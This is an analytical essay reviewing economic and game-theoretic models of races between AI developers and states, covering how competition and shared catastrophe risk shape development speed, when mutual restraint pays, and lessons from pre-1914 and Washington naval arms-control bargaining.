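A racing developer has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to win the prize, and it bears only part of the risk it creates (the hazard externality). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes to the excess speed.

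Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. It always devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

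Slower development gives safety researchers longer to learn, and a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. It also means developers spend more months running dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the learning has the larger effect, so delay makes everyone safer.

If one of three racing developers delays by a month, it loses 2.75% of what it stands to gain. Of this, 0.25% is because later profits are worth less than earlier ones, and 2.5% is because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. The delay also reduces the hazard, meaning the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the whole period. But the developer's own work creates only a third of that hazard, so delaying alone reduces it by only a third as much as a delay by all three would. The developer will therefore slow down only if a month's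 delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points.

Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, so each loses only the 0.25%, and each benefits from the restraint of the other two. They should accept every month of delay that cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, whereas racing developers would require a cut 33 times as large.

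The factor of three comes from the hazard externality. When one developer slows down, its two rivals also become safer, but it does not count their benefit. It bears the full loss from its delay and gets only a third of the total benefit. With ten equal developers, it would get a tenth.

Gan's thresholds lead to very different outcomes. He does not give the length of the takeoff period for the second row below, but his formula implies about 37 months.

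| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize, but each counts only a third | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Ending the contest accounts for much more of the improvement if we remove it before the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither order is the correct one, because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates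 acts as if every advantage of speed were three times as large.

Gan chose the inputs to describe a scenario and did not estimate them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then made the contest just fierce enough to produce that result. At that level of competition, a year's head start on two level rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. The calculation therefore shows how fierce the contest would have to be for developers to race that hard despite so much danger, but it cannot show that the contest makes them race.

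The hazard externality matters more when the danger is lower. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement when we remove it first and 44% on average. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to make developers spend more than half their compute on research, even without the assumed contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those forecasts should be lower than his 75% because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but they suggest that his figure is far from a typical view.

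The 69-month figure also depends on Gan's strange assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, which makes it nearly 2,900 times as large by the end. This growth is why capabilities still advance when developers spend only 0.06% of compute on capability research, or about one chip in 1,700, which is close to a halt. Investors might not pay for that many chips if AI were improving so slowly. A milder common rule, which may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, lowers the risk to 47%.

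If one developer alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

More spending on safety does not solve the problem by itself. If every developer had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving none for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace of development. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow development little. Under this voluntary agreement of September 2026, companies audit their safety but set their own pace.

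His common rule maximises the developers' joint profits. An agreement to follow it would therefore make developers account for one another's losses, but not for the harm a catastrophe would do to customers, other industries and people who have never used AI. Similarly, a government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the victims of a global disaster, since even China has less than a fifth of the world's people.

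In principle, the law could make a company pay for the harm it causes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a company with no competitors should pay for only part of the harm, equal to its share of the total benefit. If customers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the company gets a fifth of the benefit and should pay for a fifth of the harm. It would then choose the same release date as a government that weighed everyone's interests. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is of little use against a disaster that would cause many times that much harm.

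### Waiting for someone else to go first

The same three economists find that competition can also make companies too cautious. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period and find out whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. A firm that releases early gets a larger share of the market later. But the two systems have a lot in common, so when one firm releases its system, the other also learns something about its own.

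Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 40%. A safe system earns $10 million per period for the whole market, while an unsafe one costs $20 million and then leaves the market. Releasing in the first period loses $2 million on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), although it may pay off later. The result depends on the quality of private testing and the size of the early firm's advantage.

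If testing is perfect and a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market, the two firms race. If both waited to test, each would earn $3 million. But if only one waits, the other earns $3.4 million by releasing first, and the firm that waited earns $0.6 million. Both therefore release early and earn $2 million each. This prisoner's dilemma also harms the public, because testing would have caught the unsafe systems.

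If testing is useless and the early firm keeps only 60%, each firm prefers the other to go first. A firm that waits while its rival takes the risk earns $2.4 million, and the rival earns $1.6 million. If both release at once, each earns $2 million. If both keep waiting, neither system reaches the market.

In the full model, Choi and colleagues find that the firms race when the risk of the systems being unsafe is low. At higher risks, they hold back and hope to learn from each other. At very high risks, neither would release early even if they cooperated. The firms can also be in a stag hunt, in which each releases early only because it fears missing out.

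This suggests that competition does not always make firms rush. A company may well let a rival be the first to give an AI system access to people's bank accounts, so that it can learn from the rival's mistakes. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. Nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if the mistake is an irreversible loss of control. The incentive to wait is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry AI developers most. It also matters less when the leader expects to win nearly everything.

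### How people behave in a small AI race

All these models assume that competitors calculate well, whereas another line of research has them copy one another. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated developers imitate whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers work faster but risk losing everything. If they are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is within easy reach, the group does best with everyone safe once that risk exceeds 33%, but unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures a "dilemma zone" and find that rules against unsafe work help only there.

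In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a game that models an AI race, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and in a tie each player won 50.

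Winners, including players who tied, could also lose all their earnings to a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People in the 90% group still chose Unsafe often, even though always choosing it against someone who always chose Safe would earn about 12 units on average over nine rounds, whereas two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each.

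The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%; the difference was a negligible 0.027 standard deviations. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

They added the 10% group later, and people in it did choose Unsafe more often than people in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the test statistics and the regressions both show the direction given here.) The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for players' characteristics.

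The positive findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race. But the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were already reckless.

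The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is even weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer so when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

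The experiment cannot show that competition lowers safety because it had no comparison group who played without a rival. It also left out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and losing players faced no danger. The participants were strangers playing for small sums over about nine rounds. Companies have boards, lawyers and investors, and governments have intelligence agencies and years to think, which could make them more careful or more suspicious than the participants were.

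The models are therefore better evidence than the experiment that competition gives states and firms a reason to cut safety, though they don't measure how much real states and firms cut it. The experiment's most useful hint is that people seem to respond more to their rival's last move than to the size of the risk. Participants were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just played Safe, so this tendency could also favour safety if it holds for larger competitors.

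## When mutual restraint serves each rival's own interest

A developer that skimps on safety to win also endangers itself. If the danger is large enough, it does better to stop skimping, provided its rival stops too. The AI race is then a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Which description fits depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the value of winning.

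### The risk at which the game changes

Hunter Ash argued on Twitter that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but cannot build superintelligence without "firing" it. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that stopping makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". His post prompted part of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay that answers him with a small model.

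Set the value of joint restraint at 0, winning at W, losing at −W and a catastrophe at −D for everyone. Whoever wins the race loses control of its AI with probability p. A state that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is better than joint restraint only if

(1 − p)W > pD, so p < W/(W + D).

If both states build, each has an even chance of winning the race, so the possible gain and loss cancel out. Each then expects −pD, where p is the probability of catastrophe and D is the damage it would do. A state that refrains while its rival builds faces the same risk and is sure to lose the race, so it expects −(1 − p)W − pD, where W is the loss from being beaten. That is worse than −pD unless catastrophe is certain, so each state builds if it expects the other to.

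Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever its rival does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to refrain if the other does. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is 10%. The table gives one state's payoffs below and above this threshold, with W = 1 and D = 9.

| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
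|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Ash's figure would be right only if a catastrophe were less bad than winning is good.

Restraint can still be risky above the threshold. When p is 20%, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. When p is 11%, it needs to be about 90% sure. A rumour of cheating could therefore end an agreement between rivals whose fear of catastrophe only slightly outweighs their desire to win.

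### Which assumptions matter

The threshold comes from comparing building alone with joint restraint. Nobody loses a race in either case, so the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is or who is likelier to win. Fear of losing therefore can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to achieve. If a state considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, the confidence it needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 44% to 80% at p = 20%.

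The model also assigns a lone builder the same risk as two racing rivals, although a state with no competitor could take its time. Suppose the risk is 15% in a race but 8% for a lone builder. Building alone is then worth +0.2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. The threshold should therefore be compared with the lone builder's risk, not with an estimate of the risk in the present race.

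A third assumption, that the loser's AI is harmless, may make restraint look less attractive than it is. If each state's AI could independently cause a catastrophe, a second builder would add to the danger. With D = 9W, each state would then prefer to refrain once p exceeded about 11%, even if its rival went ahead. But the two risks are probably not fully independent, since rivals use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

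The risk above which the parties prefer joint restraint to building alone also depends on what they expect to get by stopping. If they expect a pause to end in safe AI and value that at half a victory, the threshold falls to 5%. But a commenter on the essay observes that for some decision-makers, fast progress could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who believes this might value joint restraint at −1 instead of 0, and would prefer to build alone until the risk reached 20%.

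### Rivals that can watch each other stop

The table describes a single decision, but real developers decide repeatedly and can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each stops for good. Further development raises a firm's profits, partly at its rival's expense, but both firms risk disaster until both have stopped. At each moment, a firm decides whether to continue by weighing how fast its profits would grow against the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time.

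If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a firm whose rival never started. They also go no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop as well, so it has no reason to continue out of fear.

In one of their examples, if we measure time in years, the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. A firm that is level with its rival and presses on alone could increase its profits at a rate of 80% a year, mostly by taking the rival's customers. The upper limit comes when the hazard rate also reaches 80%, after about three and a half years, and the total risk of disaster by then is 78%. The lower limit comes after less than two years, when the total risk is 44%. Two rational, perfectly informed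 firms may therefore stop only after taking a risk that hardly anyone outside the industry would accept.

Restraint is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses customers to a rival that doesn't yet know and keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If the news takes long enough to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes, each because it expects the other to go on. When news travels faster, each firm would still like the other to stop first, but it gains so little by holding out that neither does so for long. In an example with a hazard rate of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster each year, racing forever remains an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average, so even poor monitoring would rule this out when the danger is that large.

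Doubt about the rival's rationality does more damage. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be a fanatic that will never stop, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. With high trust, each is willing to stop first, and the more two rational firms trust each other, the less likely they are to race forever.

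Faster news that a rival has stopped can hurt firms that have little trust in each other. At the same extreme hazard rate, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes three years on average, two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes one year, each prefers to wait and see, so neither stops. If it takes six months, each may be willing to stop first, since a rational rival would soon follow. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 97%. If news takes a month, that upper limit falls to about 40%.

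Real companies can resume work after a pause, and systems they have already built may remain dangerous. In a brief extension of the model, danger persists after every firm stops. This danger restrains the firms only if it grows with further development. A high but constant danger prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have little left to protect.

### Rivals that can slow down

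*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI can. AI poses no danger up to the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, both firms risk disaster, even during a pause, until safety research catches up. Pacing means that two firms at the safe level advance exactly as fast as safety research does. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

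Suppose that developing AI at full speed adds 50 percentage points to the annual growth rate of a firm's profits, that a rival doing the same subtracts 45, and that safety research moves half as fast as AI can. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by half the difference, or 2.5 percentage points a year. Both firms prefer to race if the hazard rate is below 2.5% a year.

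A firm whose rival will race in any case faces a different choice. By slowing to the pace of safety research, it gives up half of its own 50%, or 25 points, and its rival's progress shrinks its profits as before. It therefore slows down only if the hazard rate is above 25%. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere beyond the safe level, the equilibria are:

| Hazard rate beyond the safe level | What the firms do |
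|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Race |
| 2.5% to 25% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 25% a year | Pace |

The middle range is a stag hunt. The range is wide in this example because a firm that develops faster gains mostly at its rival's expense. If both firms gained more from new customers, racing would be the only equilibrium over a wider range of risks.

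Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms don't have to slow down as much. If safety research moved at 90% of the speed of AI, the boundaries would fall to 0.5% and 5%. Gan's developers, by contrast, raced harder when they had to spend more on safety. Pacing also depends on starting early enough. If AI is already far beyond the safe level, safety research takes so long to catch up that firms may prefer to keep racing, even if they would have paced from the start.

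A company can also use a new model internally for months before releasing it. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when it is deployed, so a firm that cheats can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. In the example above, at a hazard rate of 3% a year, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is under about three and a half months. They can tolerate a delay of 16 months at 5% and nearly four years at 10%. At 25% or more, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, while below 2.5% they cannot sustain it even with instant disclosure.

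Disclosure matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. An outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the delay in disclosure by reporting on models before their release.

In the 2013 race model, by contrast, teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. Those teams chose their safety levels once, all at the same time, so a team could learn that the race was close but could neither see whether a rival slowed down nor threaten to speed up if it didn't. In the newer models, each firm can respond to what the other does. Firms can then use a series of test scores to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help once firms have agreed on a pace than when they have no agreement.

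### Self-interest as a reason for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control. Pausing removes this risk but slows the state down. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The outcome depends on C, how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the states are that superintelligence can be built.

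Their formulas give the results below when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. In the last column, the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Level rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
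| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Evenly matched rivals can sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above a ratio of about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. When one rival is clearly ahead, both pause above about 3.7, because the leader's advantage lets it wait and the laggard has too little chance of winning to justify the danger. In a range below 3.7, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause, since it makes a small gain in speed less likely to decide the race.

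This shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, although it is unusually attractive in the model because the pause eliminates all risk and one of the states still wins safely afterward. A real moratorium might last indefinitely or end before anyone had made superintelligence safe. A state that expected either outcome would have less to gain from joining.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly recognise how harmful losing control of AI would be. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning. Trump's refusal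 to slow down in September 2026 is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the US government, which matters most, does not think so.

### How racing can damage the racer's security

Even a government that gives little thought to losing control of AI might find that racing makes it less secure. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that races may lose to its rival or start a war before it has to worry about controlling superintelligence.

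One argument about how AI could lead to war is that nobody can count AI capabilities the way satellites count missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis confident of winning. Faster weapons also leave leaders less time to decide, which could tempt weaker states to automate nuclear launches. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might also attack the data centres before the rival gained a decisive advantage.

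The threshold model can account for this. Suppose the risk of losing control is 6% and D = 9W. Building alone is then worth +0.4, so it beats joint restraint. If building alone also carried a 5% risk of a war as bad as losing control, it would be worth −0.1. The two risks together could therefore lead a government to favour restraint, even if neither would be enough on its own.

The 5% may be too high. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. That would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also give governments less reason to want an agreement.

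### The breakout objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no such agreement would hold. He thinks that by the time both governments fear catastrophe, they will also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the passage, in which he also calls arms control around the arrival of superintelligence "extremely unstable" because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Each side would be tempted to race for a decisive advantage and would fear that the other was about to do the same.

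If he is right, the value of victory (W) rises together with the harm from a catastrophe (D). If a government comes to think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as it had supposed, but also comes to value victory ten times as highly, the threshold stays the same. This is a strong reason to doubt that growing alarm about AI will be enough to make states want a moratorium.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker when both rivals think the risk is well above the threshold. If they put the risk at 20%, a state that broke out would lower its payoff from 0 to −1.0, because it would be racing alone into the danger it feared. It would break out only if it expected its rival to do so first, or thought a lead would give it time to be careful.

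A successful pause could make building alone tempting again. If safety research during the pause cut the risk from 20% to 8%, building alone would be worth +0.2, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Although AI would be safer, the parties would need stronger enforcement than when they signed the agreement.

The possibility of breakout also limits how far Fudenberg and Koh's result applies. In their model, a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead but never wins outright, so the honest firm can still punish it by racing. If a hidden lead of a few months were enough to win for good, that punishment would come too late, and the delays of a year or more that looked tolerable above would be far too long.

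### When rivals disagree about the risk

All these models assume that both rivals see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs to matter but leave them to future work. Leaders of AI companies disagree about the danger. Amodei and Musk put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying only that it is "not zero".

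One state's low estimate of the risk can be enough to start a race that the other regards as a disaster. Suppose that state A believes the risk is 20% and state B believes it is 5%, while both consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. The two columns of the first table then describe A and B. If A refrains, B expects +0.5 from building and 0 from refraining. If A builds, B expects −0.45 from building and −1.4 from refraining. B therefore builds whatever A does. A would much rather that both refrained, but it can see that B will build, so it builds too, expecting −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it refrains.

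B still prefers joint restraint (0) to this race (−0.45), so it would sign an enforceable agreement, though it would break one that nobody could enforce. If B also believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it values the race at 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.45 = +0.12 and would reject even a perfectly enforceable agreement. If A accepted those odds, it would expect −2.28 from the same race.

A could try to change B's mind. If B raised its estimate from 5% to 12%, building alone would be worth −0.2 to B, and B would no longer want to break a promise to refrain. But B has good reason to distrust A's warnings, because A benefits from B's restraint whatever A believes. B is more likely to be persuaded by evidence that its own scientists can check.

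## Bargaining over relative power, and the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Two rivals can agree that an AI race is too dangerous, trust each other to comply with limits, and still fail to sign an agreement because they disagree over which limits to adopt. Some limits would leave one side stronger, and some the other. The payoff tables for AI races above leave out this problem because they give joint restraint a single value, whatever its terms.

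### A freeze also divides power

Suppose two rivals are competing over markets and influence worth 100 in total. The leader has 60% of their combined AI capability and the follower has 40%, and each gets a share proportional to its capability. Racing lowers each rival's payoff by 8 through expense and danger.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 60:40 | 60 | 40 |
| Race that leaves the balance at 60:40 | 52 | 32 |
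| Race in which the follower draws level | 42 | 42 |

If both expect the balance to stay at 60:40, each gains 8 by freezing. If they expect the follower to draw level, the leader gains 18 by freezing and the follower loses 2, so the follower refuses even though a freeze would bring them a combined gain of 16.

They could still agree on a different limit. Any division that gives each more than 42 is better for both than racing, so the leader could let the follower build up to 45% before both stop. But the leader would rather stop at 57:43 and the follower at 43:57, so they have to bargain.

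Optimism about a race can leave the two sides with no split that both would accept. Suppose the leader expects a race to end at 70:30, the follower expects 50:50, and each would lose 8 points by racing. The leader then wants at least 62 and the follower at least 42, which adds up to more than 100. If each would lose 15 points instead, they would accept 55 and 35, and a deal would be possible. American controls on chip exports raise the same issue, since they change the balance that any later freeze would preserve.

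### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a party gains compared with its rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states often turn down deals that would benefit them because they fear their partners will benefit more. He debated this view with two critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993).

One of them, Duncan Snidal, had argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is serious between two states but shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose each state cares only about how much more it gains than the average of the others. If there are only two states and a deal gives each of them 5, neither gains on the other, so neither has a reason to sign. With eight more states outside the deal, the average gain of the others is about 0.6,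 and each signatory comes out 4.4 ahead. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, at least while no other state can match them in AI.

The other critic, Robert Powell, attributed the concern to a state's circumstances rather than its preferences in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). A state that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a partner's gains if the partner could use them to attack it. It can worry less when war would be too damaging for the attacker. Nuclear deterrence should therefore make an AI agreement easier, as long as neither side expects AI to undermine deterrence.

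Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats relative gains as a commitment problem. In such a problem, a deal that both sides would accept today fails because one side will later have the power or incentive to break it. Suppose a deal gives A 3 and B 8, and B could later use its extra strength to extort 4 from A, leaving A 1 worse off than without the deal. B can promise not to do this, but nobody can enforce the promise. Retaliation, the usual remedy, works poorly because the deal has weakened A's ability to carry it out.

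If B could pay A 2.5 at the start, each would gain 5.5 and the balance would not change. Fearon points out that concerns about relative gains block a deal only if the parties cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance, and that realists had not explained why they couldn't. He also found little evidence in Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and Europe that either side feared military threats or economic extortion; both may simply have wanted a larger share.

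Power can also shift for reasons unrelated to the deal. Suppose the leader could lock in the 60:40 balance now by racing, for a net payoff of 52, but expects the follower to overtake it during a pause and then take 60 of the 100. The follower would willingly promise to leave the leader 55, but once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep that promise. The leader therefore races and gets 52 instead of 55, while the follower gets 32 instead of 45.

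### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

A long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon accepts this but points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more its terms matter and the longer each side may hold out for better ones.

Imagine two possible agreements. One gives A a benefit of 6 a year and B a benefit of 5, and the other does the reverse. Neither side gets anything until one gives way. Winning the dispute brings an extra 1 a year, which is worth 10 today to a government that discounts the future by 10% a year and 20 to one that discounts it by 5%. Holding out for another year costs 5 in both cases. In Fearon's model, the standoff lasts an average of one year at a discount rate of 10% and two years at 5%. (These figures come from the equilibrium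 with the most delay. In others the two sides settle sooner.)

The model allows only two agreements, although real negotiators can usually split the difference. If each side knows how badly the other wants a deal, bargaining theory generally predicts that they will compromise at once. But governments hide how badly they want a deal, and a government that needs one badly may hold out to look as if it doesn't.

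Fearon's argument also implies that hard bargaining over exact numbers is a sign that both sides think they could enforce the agreement. Governments that expect an agreement to collapse have little reason to fight over its details, so they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all.

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union refused inspections and American officials said arms control was impossible without them. He thinks the terms were the larger obstacle. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviets to give way first. A government confident of its lead in AI could reason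 the same way.

### Two failures before 1914

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II invited the other powers to a conference on limiting armaments, which met at The Hague the next year. Russia was struggling to afford the new quick-firing artillery that its rivals were adopting. Its delegates proposed that no country enlarge its army for five years or its naval budget for three. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, objected that an army's strength also depended on its training, railways and fortresses, all of which Russia could go on improving under the freeze. The conference rejected the proposal and agreed only that lower military spending would be desirable.

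Germany was then starting to build a battle fleet that could threaten Britain's. The race intensified in 1906, when Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a compromise. The Germans were willing to slow their next building programme if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war involving Germany. Britain offered only to promise that it would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because its neutrality could have left France to fight Germany without British help.

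The talks failed mainly over this promise, and the two sides were soon fairly close on ships. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, announced in March 1912 that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. A year later Admiral Tirpitz, who had created the German fleet, said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10, the same margin. Britain and Germany never put the ratio in a treaty, but the naval race slackened anyway because Germany needed the money for its army.

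### The Washington bargain

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race. As president-elect in December 1920, Warren Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Congress was unwilling to pay for it. In Japan, naval construction took up as much as a third of the national budget, according to Markle's *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985).

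On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships for ten years. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, built or planned, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25. This would leave the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6.

Hughes had concluded that if each country argued from its own needs, their demands would escalate without end. Markle's account of the two navies supports his conclusion. The US Navy's General Board wanted twice Japan's strength because an American fleet would have to fight far from home. Japan's delegates asked for 70% of American strength. Japanese naval officers believed that an attacker needed a fleet 1.5 times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be below that threshold at a ratio of 10:7, with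 1.43 times Japan's strength, and above it at 10:6, with 1.67 times.

Existing strength gave the negotiators a starting point that did not depend on anyone's war plans. In a telegram that month, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes described the choice as "competition in production or stopping where we are". He claimed that the real ratio, counting ships under construction, was closer to 10:5 than 10:6. Under the final treaty, the difference between 10:6 and 10:7 was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

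Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, eventually accepted the 10:6 ratio because he feared that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength. By contrast, the follower in the first table refused the freeze because it expected to catch up. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also understood that a treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan.

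Japan worried that American bases on Guam and in the Philippines would let the American fleet fight close to Japan. Hughes knew that Congress would not pay to fortify these islands, so he gave up little by agreeing not to fortify them in exchange for Japan's acceptance of the ratio. The three powers agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on specified Pacific islands. They exempted Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and Japan's main islands, and Britain insisted on exempting Singapore.

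Japan nearly upset the arrangement by refusing to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, let Japan keep it. To restore the ratio, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both countries scrapped older ships in return.

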